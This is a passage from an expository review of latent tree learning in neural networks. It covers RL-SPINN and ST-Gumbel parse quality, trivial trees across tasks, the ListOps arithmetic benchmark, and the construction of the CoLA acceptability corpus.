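Williams and colleagues trained RL-SPINN, ST-Gumbel and their baselines on just under a million sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI combined. MultiNLI is a newer inference corpus with longer sentences from more varied sources, which they expected to encourage more consistent and interpretable trees. They ran each model five times, each time with new random starting weights and new settings drawn from a range that worked. They report the test accuracy of the run that did best on separate development data.

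They also trained each tree-based model with and without a leaf GRU, a small sequential network that does the same job as the leaf LSTM of Choi and colleagues but reads the sentence in both directions. The table gives the figure with the leaf GRU before the slash and the figure without it after. SPINN-NC is the closest comparison for ST-Gumbel. It uses the same kind of TreeLSTM but learned to parse by copying the Stanford Parser, a conventional parsing program.

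| Source of the trees | MultiNLI accuracy | Treebank F1 | Self-F1 | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tree (LSTM) | 69.1 | – | – | – |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 / 67.5 | 19.0 / 22.8 | 49.9 / 41.2 | 4.1 / 4.6 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 / 67.4 | 13.2 / 13.1 | 92.7 / 98.5 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| SPINN-NC | 68.1 / 67.8 | 54.3 / 45.3 | 73.2 / 67.6 | 6.1 / 6.3 |
| Stanford Parser | 68.2 / 67.6 | – | – | 5.7 |
| Random | 68.0 / 66.2 | 21.3 | 32.6 | 4.4 |
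| Balanced | 68.2 / 66.5 | 21.3 | 100 | 3.9 |

ST-Gumbel was the most accurate model, but it beat the LSTM, which uses no tree, by only 0.4 points, less than the standard error of either score. ST-Gumbel beat random trees by 1.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, and Williams and colleagues conclude that the learned trees help the network represent sentences. But the Stanford Parser's trees were only 0.2 points better than random ones when the model had a leaf GRU, and 1.4 points better when it did not. The leaf GRU, like the leaf LSTM, seems to reduce how much a poor tree hurts accuracy.

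ST-Gumbel's trees were no closer to the treebank's than random trees were. It found 19% of the noun phrases with the leaf GRU and 24% without it, compared with 22% for random trees, and it found fewer prepositional phrases than random trees did. SPINN-NC found 49% of the noun phrases with the leaf GRU. The treebank's news text might have put models trained on inference data at a disadvantage, so Williams and colleagues also compared the trees for MultiNLI sentences with the Stanford Parser's. SPINN-NC scored 70.5 with the leaf GRU, ST-Gumbel 23.7 and random trees 27.0.

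### How RL-SPINN became a sequential network

RL-SPINN had the highest self-F1 of any trained model, but this is weak evidence that it had found a grammar, because its trees were almost entirely left-branching. Their F1 with strictly left-branching trees was 95.0 with the leaf GRU and 99.1 without it. If two runs each share 99.1% of their constituents with the left-branching trees, they must share at least 98.2% with each other. The self-F1 was 98.5, so left-branching accounts for almost all of the agreement between runs. The few exceptions were nearly all in sentences of fewer than seven words.

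A model that builds trees from SHIFT and REDUCE moves can easily reach this solution by choosing REDUCE whenever the rules allow, whatever the words are. Williams and colleagues note that adding a large constant bias to the score of REDUCE is enough. REINFORCE makes this solution hard to leave, because once the probability of REDUCE is close to one, the parser almost never samples a different tree to learn from.

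The collapse to left-branching trees did not always happen. The original model of Yogatama and colleagues, trained on SNLI, produced trees with an F1 of 41.4 against left-branching trees and 41.7 against the Stanford Parser's. Williams and colleagues could tune their version to produce similar trees, but the settings that gave the best accuracy on the inference task produced left-branching ones. One early run converged on right-branching trees instead.

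### What ST-Gumbel did

ST-Gumbel's trees varied in shape but were shallow. The model gave a probability of less than one in ten billion to many merges, generally those that would have made a tree unnecessarily deep. It spread the probability fairly evenly over the rest, so its choices among shallow trees were largely arbitrary. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees make learning easier because each word's vector goes through fewer merges before it reaches the classifier.

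The model also tended to merge the first two and last two words of a sentence. With the leaf GRU, it made the first two words a constituent in 77.4% of its trees, compared with about 50% of random and balanced trees and 27.7% of trees from the SPINN baselines. This is correct for a sentence that begins with "the cat", but it also produced constituents such as "Kings frequently". At the end of a sentence, the model nearly always joined a word to a punctuation mark. The tendency to merge the first two words may explain why ST-Gumbel beat random trees at finding interjections, one of its few successes on the treebank, because interjections are short and usually come first.

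The results for negation looked more promising. The model tended to pair a negative word, such as "not" or "none", with the next word. With the leaf GRU, it did so about 67% of the time in every run. Without it, the rate was above 90% in some runs and lower in others. Random trees pair these words 34% of the time and balanced trees 50%. The pairing is sensible when "not" modifies only the next word. In "not at all", however, it makes "not at" a constituent and separates "at" from "all".

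ST-Gumbel treated small grammatical words differently from sentence to sentence. In a sentence about students who acted with horror, it made "the students acted with" a constituent, though that phrase can't answer any question, while "with horror" can answer "how did the students react?" In another tree, it joined "discussed" to "the" and left out the noun that "the" belongs to. Williams and colleagues found no syntactic or semantic theory that these trees seemed to follow.

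### Trivial trees on ten tasks

If shallow but ungrammatical trees help ST-Gumbel, trees that contain no grammar at all should also do well on other tasks. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested this on ten tasks in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*. Five were classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news item. Two concerned the relation between a pair of sentences, and three required generating a sentence. They changed only the tree and averaged five runs. The table shows four of the tasks, with a leaf network that reads in both directions. BLEU scores generated text by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text.

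| Source of the trees | Relation between two nouns (accuracy) | SNLI (accuracy) | English–Chinese translation (BLEU) | Reproducing a sentence (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional parser | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.2 | 82.9 | 22.3 | 75.3 |
| Balanced | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 67.7 | 82.8 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |
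| No tree (LSTM in both directions) | 67.4 | 82.8 | 21.3 | 67.0 |

On nine of the ten tasks, the best kind of trivial tree did at least as well as the parser's trees, and on the other it was 0.1 points behind. Picking the best of three kinds after the fact favours the trivial trees a little, but balanced trees alone matched or beat the parser's on eight tasks. Most differences on the classification tasks were less than a point. Differences were larger on the generation tasks, with the largest being 7.5 points between right-branching and parsed trees in reproducing a sentence.

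Shi and colleagues argue that a tree works well when it places the important words close to the sentence vector. The generating network writes from left to right, so an error in the first word affects all the others. A right-branching tree merges the first word last, which leaves it one step from the sentence vector. To check this explanation, they measured how much a small change to each word's vector would alter the sentence vector. The right-branching networks responded mostly to the early words, while the left-branching networks and the two-way LSTM also responded strongly to the last words.

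Balanced trees do not favour particular words, and Shi and colleagues attribute the success of these trees to their shallowness. They generated trees using a probability, ρ, of splitting a group of words in half instead of removing its last word. At ρ = 0 every tree was left-branching, and at ρ = 1 every tree was balanced. On the three tasks where balanced trees had beaten the LSTM by the widest margins, performance tended to rise with ρ as the trees got shallower. Balanced trees also gained most on long sentences. SNLI sentences average only 11 words, which may be why the choice of tree made so little difference there.

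Given these results, ST-Gumbel may have done well on the inference task because its trees were nearly as shallow as balanced ones, rather than because they captured grammar. The results don't show that grammar is useless for understanding sentences, and Shi and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this. A network might learn some syntax from the task without an explicit tree, in which case a parser's tree would add little.

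### Could the trees follow another grammar?

A network with a low F1 might still be following a different analysis of English from the Penn Treebank's. Reynolds, Arora and Schneider (2022), in *CGELBank*, based a treebank on the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, partly because they thought the Penn Treebank's scheme did not account coherently for both constituents and grammatical functions. Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) differs more radically, because it can combine incomplete parts. As *Modeling structure-building in the brain with CCG parsing and large language models* (2022) explains, CCG gives "Mary reads papers" both a right-branching and a left-branching tree with the same meaning, and "Mary reads" is a constituent in the left-branching tree. *A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing* cites linguists who consider such constituents necessary to explain coordination,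 as in "Mary writes and John reviews papers".

*Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* defines the correct parse of a sentence as the one the treebank assigns to it. This rule is reasonable for comparing parsers trained on the same treebank, but it does not help with a network that was never trained on one and may have learned a different grammar.

Williams and colleagues give a better answer by comparing the trees from different runs. If ST-Gumbel outperformed its rivals because it had found a better grammar than the Penn Treebank's, it should have found roughly the same grammar on every run. Its self-F1, which measures agreement between runs, was 49.9 with the leaf GRU and 41.2 without it, compared with 67.6 to 73.2 for models that had learned from a parser and 32.6 for random trees. ST-Gumbel's preferences for shallow trees and for pairs at the edges of sentences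 might account for much of its advantage over random trees.

The odd constituents are weaker evidence than Williams and colleagues suggest. They apply the standard assumption that every constituent must have a meaning that contributes to the meaning of the sentence, and they count "discussed the" as a failure. But CCG can combine a verb that needs a noun phrase with a determiner that needs a noun, so it can treat "discussed the" as a constituent with a meaning. CCG could also accept many of RL-SPINN's left-branching trees. The case against RL-SPINN is that its trees barely depend on the words, so it has no grammar, even if some of its trees are defensible.

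A model can produce poor trees consistently, as RL-SPINN does, so a high self-F1 does not show that the trees are good. Of the four later models that Kim and colleagues compared, the one with the highest self-F1, 82.3, had the lowest treebank F1, 47.3. Runs may also disagree because some sentences have several good trees, so a low self-F1 does not show that every run failed. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) gives this as one possible reason why newer models also change their trees when retrained.

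Low self-F1 also does not rule out a single lucky run. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) trained many copies of one model on sentences from a small artificial grammar, so they could check each tree against all the trees the grammar allowed. The share of valid trees on new sentences ranged from 1% to 100%, depending only on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then kept the third of the runs that agreed most with the others, assuming that successful runs resemble one another while failed runs go wrong in different ways. A final model trained on the combined trees of those runs produced valid trees for 93% of new sentences, compared with 42% for the best trivial trees.

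No ST-Gumbel run stood out in this way when Williams and colleagues scored it against the treebank. The best of the five had an F1 of 20.1 with the leaf GRU and 25.0 without it. A run that had found a good grammar unlike the Penn Treebank's could still have scored that low. Nobody has a complete list of the valid trees for English sentences, so such a run could only be found by reading its trees.

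## Checking whether the task or the learner is at fault

There are two possible explanations for why RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel learn poor trees. Natural language inference may not reward good trees, as the success of trivial trees suggests, or the networks may be unable to find good trees even when a task rewards them. It is hard to tell which is right using English, so Nangia and Bowman (2018) used an artificial task, *ListOps*. Each example has one correct tree, and they knew of no very different tree that would work reasonably well.

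### Arithmetic on nested lists

A ListOps example is a list of digits with an operation at the front, and any item in the list can be another list. MAX gives the largest item, MIN the smallest, MED the median (rounded down) and SUM_MOD the last digit of the sum. The answer is always a single digit, so the task is to classify each expression into one of ten classes. There are 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The network is trained only on expressions and their answers, so it has to learn from these what MAX means and what a closing bracket does.

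"[MAX" counts as one symbol and so does "]", so [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ] has nine symbols. A TreeLSTM with the correct tree can evaluate it in eight merges:

1. Merge "[MAX" with 2. The largest item so far is 2.
2. Add 9. The largest item is now 9.
3. Merge "[MIN" with 4. The smallest item so far is 4.
4. Add 7. The smallest item is still 4.
5. Add "]". The inner list is finished and its value is 4.
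6. Merge the unfinished MAX list with the finished MIN list. The largest item is still 9.
7. Add 0. The largest item is still 9.
8. Add "]". The answer is 9.

The vector at each step only has to store one list's operation and a running result (for MED, a tally of the digits so far). This is why the correct tree is left-branching within each list. In a right-branching tree, the network would reach the operation last and would have to store every item until then.

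An LSTM reads the same symbols from left to right. When it reaches the 7, it has to store that the inner list is a MIN whose smallest item so far is 4, and that the outer list is a MAX whose largest item so far is 9. With ten lists open, it has to store ten operations and ten running results and use them in reverse order. The amount to store grows with the depth of the nesting, but the network's vectors have a fixed size. Nangia and Bowman made the nesting deep for this reason, and a symbol is on average 9.6 merges away from the finished vector.

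The example also shows a weakness in the task, because a network could ignore the brackets, pick the largest digit and still get the right answer. That shortcut fails on [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 9 ] 0 ], where it gives 9 but the answer is 4. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, point out that MAX, MIN and MED can often give the right result from only some of their arguments, and they generated a version of ListOps that excludes such cases. Shortcuts may account for some of the correct answers on the original ListOps.

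### The first results

Nangia and Bowman trained each 128D network four times, except the TreeLSTM with correct trees. The table gives accuracy, the F1 between the network's trees and the correct ones, and self-F1.

| Network or trees | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy | F1, best run | F1, mean | Self-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM with correct trees | 98.7 | – | – | – | – |
| LSTM | 74.4 | 71.5 | – | – | – |
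| RL-SPINN | 64.8 | 60.7 | 71.1 | 39.8 | 30.8 |
| ST-Gumbel | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| Left-branching trees | – | – | – | 41.6 | – |
| Random trees | – | – | – | 24.2 | 30.1 |

With correct trees, even a 48D TreeLSTM reached 94.7%, while a 1,024D LSTM reached at most 74.4%. The TreeLSTM can therefore learn the arithmetic, and most of its advantage comes from the tree. RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel use the same kind of merging function, and their only added task was to find the tree, but they did worse than the LSTM, which has no tree. Both improved with up to 990,000 training examples, but more slowly than the LSTM.

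Across four runs, RL-SPINN's trees had F1 scores against the correct trees ranging from 18.5 to 71.1. The average of 39.8 is slightly lower than the score for using a left-branching tree every time, and different runs agreed with each other about as much as random trees do. Even the best run, whose trees were fairly good, answered fewer questions correctly than the LSTM. In a deeply nested expression, a single wrong merge can make the answer wrong.

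A wrong merge does not always produce a wrong answer. In one expression, RL-SPINN merged the beginnings of three nested SUM_MOD lists into a constituent that makes no sense as a list, but its answer was still right because a sum is the same however the numbers are grouped.

### The coordination problem

Nangia and Bowman suspected that the networks kept changing their way of parsing, so the merging function never had stable trees to learn from. The reverse can also happen. REINFORCE gives the parser only noisy gradients, so it learns more slowly than the composer, the part of the network that computes the answer from the tree. The composer therefore adapts to the parser's poor early trees. If these are left-branching, the composer will probably compute a worse answer from the correct tree, because it has rarely had to build that tree's parts. The parser then gets a low reward for the correct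 tree and becomes less likely to choose it again. Drozdov and Bowman described this in 2017 as the coadaptation problem.

Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin tried to solve it in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (2019). They kept ST-Gumbel's bottom-up parser but gave the parser and the composer separate weights. In ST-Gumbel, the parser scores vectors the composer has built, so every change to the composer also changes the parser's choices. With separate weights, each can learn at its own rate.

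Havrylov and colleagues also changed the baseline that REINFORCE subtracts from the reward. A running average of past rewards is the same for every expression, but a short expression such as [MAX 1 0 ] is much easier than one with five nested lists. The parser would therefore learn to avoid whatever it did on long expressions, including the good merges. Their self-critical baseline is instead the reward for the tree that the parser currently ranks highest for the same expression, so a sampled tree is reinforced only if it does better than that tree.

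Finally, they updated the parser 15 times for each sample of trees, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO removes the incentive to move a tree's probability more than a set fraction from its value before the updates. For example, if the fraction is 20% and the tree started at 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. The parser can thus catch up with the composer without making large changes in response to a few noisy rewards. Another term in the objective favours spreading probability over many trees, so that the parser doesn't commit to one way of parsing too early.

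The table gives the mean accuracy on ListOps over five runs.

| Baseline | Without PPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| Running average | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| Self-critical | 64.0 | 99.2 |

Neither the self-critical baseline nor PPO helped much alone, but with both, all five runs scored at least 98.2%. When the parser and composer shared weights again, accuracy fell to 64.7%. The full model did nearly as well on expressions of up to 1,000 symbols, after training on none longer than 130.

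The network's parser had also learned which expressions were well formed. Havrylov and colleagues removed an operation or a closing bracket from each test expression and compared the parser's final vectors for valid and broken expressions. The cosine between an expression's vector and that of one randomly chosen valid expression distinguished the two with 99.99% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the composer's vectors reached only 75%. Like the other latent tree networks, this one builds a tree even for an invalid string, but its parser's vectors contain the information needed to reject it, even though training rewarded only correct answers.

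The success depended on the training conditions. Replacing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, with the more common Adam lowered the average accuracy to 73.0%, though the best run reached 99.0%. In *NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge Ordered Memory Baselines*, Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe (2023) trained the PPO version on 20,000 examples instead of 90,000, and it scored between 57% and 59%. They also tested Ordered Memory, a network that parses from left to right. Its accuracy was 99.93% when trained on all 90,000 examples and fell to 61% with 20,000.

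On English, the same method again produced trivial trees. Two of the four models that Havrylov and colleagues trained on MultiNLI produced left-branching trees, and in general their trees for inference and for film reviews were close to balanced. The settings that gave the best accuracy on MultiNLI left out the term that encourages exploration and updated the parser only once per sample, so tuning for accuracy removed much of what had made the parser work on ListOps. Since the learner can find the correct trees when the answer depends on them, its trivial trees on MultiNLI are good evidence that the inference task is at fault because its answers don't depend on the correct trees. The evidence is not conclusive, because English trees are also harder to find.

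### Right answers from wrong trees

Accuracy on ListOps is evidence about the trees a network learns only if the network can't get the answer another way. In *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming*, Corro and Titov (2019) found a case where it could. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on (its head) instead of grouping words into constituents. Their parser scores every possible link, adds Gumbel noise to the scores and finds the highest-scoring complete tree. In training, they replaced each hard choice in the search with a softmax so that gradients could pass through it.

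Corro and Titov's network passes information along the links of a tree a fixed number of times, which is too few to carry a result from the innermost list to the outermost. They therefore changed the task from finding the value of the expression to counting the items in each list. In the correct dependency tree, each operation is the head of its items and of its closing bracket. In [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ], "[MAX" is the head of five symbols and has four items, and "[MIN" is the head of three symbols and has two items. The network only has to count the symbols under each operation and subtract one. To make sure that it used the tree, Corro and Titov gave it the same vector for every symbol.

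With the noise, the network counted correctly 99.6% of the time, and 99.7% of its links were correct. Without the noise, it counted correctly 98.1% of the time, but only 83.2% of its links were correct. Corro and Titov suspect that the LSTM, which reads the expression before the parser scores the links, had already done the counting. It could then pass on the answer by giving each operation the right number of links, even if some led to the wrong symbols. Counting accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

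They also tried the method on English, where their best model scored 73.0% on MultiNLI, against 68.1% for the same network without trees. But all the links in the trees they inspected ran from left to right. English needs links in both directions, since "cat" comes after its modifier "old" in "the old cat", while "saw" comes before its object "the man" in "saw the man".

### ListOps and transformers

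ListOps is now mainly used to test whether a network can handle longer or deeper expressions than it saw in training. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023), a descendant of ST-Gumbel trained on expressions of at most 100 symbols reached 37.9% accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols. The same network reached 86.7% when it kept several candidate trees instead of one. A further change, which let gradients reach more of the discarded candidates, made the accuracy nearly perfect. *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) then reduced the method's memory use by a factor of 10 to 16.

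Csordás and colleagues trained transformers on expressions nested up to five deep and tested them on expressions seven or eight deep. An ordinary transformer scored 98% at the trained depths but 74% at the greater ones, and an LSTM scored 99% and 71%. They then changed the transformer so that each symbol's vector could stay unchanged until the results it needed were ready, and so that attention favoured the nearest match. The new network scored 99% on the deeper expressions. It builds no explicit tree, but in one example they examined, the items of each list attended to its operation, and the network evaluated the innermost lists first.

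In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained several networks on a million ListOps expressions of up to 40 symbols, nested at most three deep. On test expressions with the same limits on nesting and on items per list, some of them longer than any in training, the best transformer averaged 68.2% and the LSTM 65.9%. A network that merges symbols in a balanced tree, regardless of the brackets, averaged 84.1%, which shows that a network can do fairly well on ListOps with the wrong tree. No network averaged more than 54% when the nesting went up to five.

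Some very small transformers now solve the task completely. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for ListOps, with 4,416 weights. The network keeps a running count that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, so the count is highest inside the most deeply nested lists. It evaluates those lists, replaces them with their values and repeats until no brackets remain. After training on expressions nested one or two deep, with at most three items per list, it was right on every test expression from depth 3 to depth 30, the longest of which had about 41,000 symbols. Ordinary transformers that applied one layer repeatedly and were trained in the same way scored about 40% at depth 3 and no better than chance at depth 10.

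### What the brackets give away

Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their model "counts brackets rather than inferring the structure". This limits what any network's success on ListOps can show about grammar, because English speakers do not mark constituents with brackets. If they wrote "[[the keys [to [the cabinet]]] [are [on [the table]]]]", a network could find the end of the subject by counting. Without the brackets, it has to know that "to" begins a phrase that modifies "keys" and that "are" cannot belong to that phrase. ListOps also has just 15 symbols and one correct tree per expression, whereas English has a huge vocabulary and many sentences with more than one tree. Failing ListOps is therefore strong evidence against a learner, because the brackets mark the structure and the answer depends on it, but passing is weaker evidence in its favour, because the learner may still be unable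 to find unmarked structure.

A test of grammar in English needs a task whose answer depends on structure. One way to check this is to compare a network given good parse trees with a network given none. The gap in accuracy was 24 points on ListOps, but Shi and colleagues found no gap on SNLI, so learning to parse could hardly improve a network's score on that task. The trees need to be scored too, since Corro and Titov's network could count correctly even with many wrong links. Judging whether a sentence is acceptable is a more promising task, because some errors, such as "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", depend on the sentence's structure.

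## Building a corpus of acceptability judgements

To test a network on acceptability, researchers need thousands of sentences that people have already judged, including many unacceptable ones. Few people write unacceptable sentences on purpose, but linguists use them as evidence about grammar and mark them with an asterisk. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, built CoLA from 10,657 of linguists' acceptable and unacceptable examples and kept the linguists' labels.

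They first justify the test by noting that acceptability judgements are the main evidence for many theories of grammar. Speakers hear a sharp contrast between "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", whether or not they have studied grammar. Like a grammar in Chomsky's sense, an acceptability classifier separates the sentences of a language from other strings of words, so researchers can compare the classifier with a grammar. They can also compare it with ordinary speakers, who can take the test without any training.

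The test is also broad, since a single acceptability classifier can cover every construction that linguists have written examples about. The agreement problems of Linzen and colleagues cover only one rule. Probing tasks, which train a small classifier to predict from a network's vectors a property such as whether the subject is singular or plural, cover one property at a time.

Earlier researchers had produced bad sentences by other means, such as deleting words from good ones or collecting errors from learners' essays. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, used machine translation to turn English sentences into another language and back. Translation through Japanese turned "their firepower was deadly" into "firepower they were fatal". Such a sentence may contain several errors, so a network could reject it without knowing any particular rule.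 Linguists build their examples to isolate one construction, and the bad ones are usually bad for a single reason. For example, "Betsy donated Andy a book" differs from the acceptable "Betsy gave Andy a book" only in its verb.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The second motive for CoLA was an old dispute about how children learn language. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, speakers end up with a rich and uniform grammar, but the speech they hear as children is too limited and messy for them to learn that grammar from data alone. Children must therefore be born with some knowledge of grammar, which Chomsky called Universal Grammar. The argument has many critics, but much of linguistics still builds on it.

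Neural networks can be used to test the claim about data. If a network with no built-in grammar, trained on no more language than a child hears, judged sentences as well as people do, the claim would be false for the constructions tested. Warstadt and colleagues therefore trained their networks on 100 to 200 million words. They estimate that a child in an affluent family hears about 45 million words by age four and would reach 100 million at about nine. They also left out grammatical annotation, such as part-of-speech tags, because children don't receive any.

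But the training was supervised, so the classifier also learned from labelled examples, including unacceptable sentences. Unacceptable examples play no apparent role in how children learn, so Warstadt and colleagues stress that a supervised classifier's success cannot refute the argument. Failure would not confirm it either, because a better network might succeed with the same data.

They defend the labels by arguing that the network gets nearly all its linguistic knowledge from unlabelled text, and that the labels only teach the classifier how to use it. Bowman argued similarly in his Gothenburg talk that the labels ensure the model learns the right definition of acceptability. This defence is weaker for some constructions. Many of CoLA's sentences illustrate which verbs can appear in which patterns, and Warstadt and colleagues suspect that their classifiers learned some of these facts from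 the labels. A fairer test would not use labels, but they knew of no reliable way to get yes-or-no judgements from a network trained only on unlabelled text.

### Acceptability and grammaticality

A sentence is grammatical if the grammar of the language generates it, and acceptable if it sounds right to native speakers. Grammaticality is a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) compare acceptability to perceptions such as brightness or pain, which experimenters can only measure by asking people to report them. Lau and colleagues treat grammaticality as one of several influences on acceptability, along with how plausible the meaning is and how hard the sentence is to process.

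Grammaticality and acceptability can therefore differ. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" follows the ordinary rules for relative clauses, but most readers lose track of who did what and reject it. Conversely, many readers miss the error in "The key to the cabinets are missing", because "cabinets" is an attractor for people as well as for networks. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) list both kinds of mismatch in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, and believe that most syntacticians expect them to be rare.

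CoLA's labels fall somewhere between the two notions, because each records how a sentence sounded to a linguist, who was often defending a theory about it. *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (Juzek, 2025) pairs the published labels of 1,000 sentences with ratings from ordinary speakers, and the two matched in about 83% of cases. Machine learning models predicted the speakers' ratings considerably better than the published labels, so a classifier trained on published labels may have the harder task.

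### Yes, no or somewhere in between

CoLA labels each sentence either acceptable or unacceptable, as linguists usually do with asterisks. Lau and colleagues argue that acceptability is a matter of degree. They asked online workers to rate the naturalness of 2,500 sentences. Of these, 500 came from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English, and the rest were made by machine-translating such sentences into one of four other languages and back. Workers rated the sentences with two options, four options or a sliding scale. The average ratings from the three formats were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.94), and individual workers often chose the middle of the sliding scale.

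People might use the middle of a scale just because it is there. To check this, Lau and colleagues had workers use the same slider to rate how odd or even numbers were, and how fat or thin people in pictures were. Workers rarely placed numbers near the middle. The sentence ratings looked much more like the body weight ratings.

Lau and colleagues also tested 100 examples from a syntax textbook by David Adger, half of them marked as unacceptable. Many of the textbook's acceptable sentences got lower ratings than some of its unacceptable ones. Removing sentences with odd meanings did not make the ratings less graded. They concede that this does not prove that grammar itself is graded, because a strict grammar could still produce graded judgements if other influences, such as processing effort, also affected them.

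Warstadt and colleagues kept the yes-or-no labels, reasoning that linguists' examples are the evidence that experts consider most relevant to their theories. In the later study by Sprouse and colleagues, published labels had a correlation with speakers' average ratings of 0.87 for Adger's textbook and 0.78 for a sample from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, so they accounted for 75% and 61% of the variation in the ratings. That is good enough for comparing networks, but CoLA's labels do not distinguish borderline sentences from clear ones, and a classifier's mistakes on borderline sentences should count for less.

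### Choosing the sentences

CoLA draws on 23 sources, including textbooks, journal articles and a handbook. The largest is an undergraduate textbook by Jong-Bok Kim and Peter Sells, with 1,965 sentences. Beth Levin's reference work on English verbs is second, with 1,459. Another large source is John Ross's 1967 dissertation, which identified many of the limits on which positions in a sentence question words can move from. Overall, 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, but the share is 59.2% in an article on comparatives and 84.5% in one of the textbooks.

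Warstadt and colleagues kept all the usable acceptable examples but only some kinds of unacceptable ones. The table gives their example of each kind.

| Kind of violation | Example | In CoLA? | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | Maryann should leaving. | Yes | "Should" requires the form "leave" |
| Syntactic | What did Bill buy potatoes and? | Yes | A question word cannot stand for one of two items joined by "and" |
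| Semantic | Kim persuaded it to rain. | Yes | "Persuade" requires an object with a mind |
| Pragmatic | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. | No | It makes sense only in a far-fetched situation |
| Unavailable meaning | He loves John. | No | It cannot mean that John loves himself, but is fine with another meaning |
| Prescriptive | Prepositions are good to end sentences with. | No | It breaks a rule that people learn from teachers, not naturally |
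| Invented word | This train is arrivable. | No | A network that works with whole words cannot judge one it has never seen |

Semantic violations are hard to distinguish from pragmatic ones. Lau and colleagues asked five linguistically trained speakers to mark which of 219 textbook sentences were semantically or pragmatically odd. Their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another team following the same policy might well have removed different sentences from CoLA.

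Leaving out unavailable meanings had a larger effect. *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) estimated what kinds of English evidence appeared in *Linguistic Inquiry* from 2001 to 2010. Standard acceptability judgements made up about 48%. Another 15% concerned whether two noun phrases could refer to the same person or thing, and 23% concerned other aspects of interpretation. CoLA tests neither. For example, "Bo is easy to please" and "Bo is eager to please" are both acceptable, but speakers know that Bo is the one being pleased in the first and the one pleasing others in the second. A classifier could label both sentences correctly without representing this difference.

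### Editing and splitting the corpus

The sentences needed some editing before a network could use them. Linguists often compress two examples into one, as in "Betsy gave/\*donated Andy a book", which Warstadt and colleagues split into one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. They completed fragments, so that "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover", which is still unacceptable. To exclude words that a network might rarely have seen, they allowed only the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus. They replaced other words by hand while keeping the point of each example. "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily", since both verbs can take the thing acted on as their subject.

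In fewer than 3% of cases, the linguist used a mark other than a plain asterisk. Warstadt and colleagues removed sentences with a single question mark, which signals mild doubt, and those with a hash sign, which usually signals an odd meaning. They labelled sentences with a stronger mark, such as an asterisk plus a question mark, as unacceptable. Bowman's draft of the corpus had left out all the doubtful sentences.

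The draft also split sentences randomly into training and test sets, so some of a linguist's examples could appear in training and very similar ones in the test. The final version instead splits the corpus by source. Seventeen sources, with 9,608 sentences, are in-domain, and 8,551 of these sentences form the training set. The other six sources are out-of-domain, with 1,049 sentences, none of which appear in training. They include articles on the passive, on relative clauses and on gapping, the omission of a repeated verb, as in "Mary ate rice and John beans". A classifier that had learned only the habits of particular authors, or the constructions they discuss, should do worse on these six sources.

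### How well people agree with the labels

Warstadt and colleagues asked five PhD students in linguistics to judge 200 of the sentences. They chose linguists because the classifiers would learn from thousands of expert judgements, an unfair advantage over ordinary speakers. On average, the students agreed with 86.1% of the labels and had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.697, where perfect agreement scores 1 and always giving the same answer scores 0. They did slightly better on the out-of-domain sentences (87.2%) than on the in-domain ones (85.0%), so the six held-out sources are not harder for people.

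Even the students' majority vote contradicted 13% of the labels. Some of these conflicts arose because the software that extracted the text from the publications sometimes misread it, so a label that was right for the printed sentence could be wrong for the one in the corpus. Others are probably real disagreements, since a label may rest on one linguist's judgement, and some sentences are hard to interpret without the discussion around them. A classifier that matched 95% of the labels would therefore not necessarily judge English sentences better than the students, because it might have learned the linguists' opinions, including the disputed ones.

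### Do linguists' judgements replicate?

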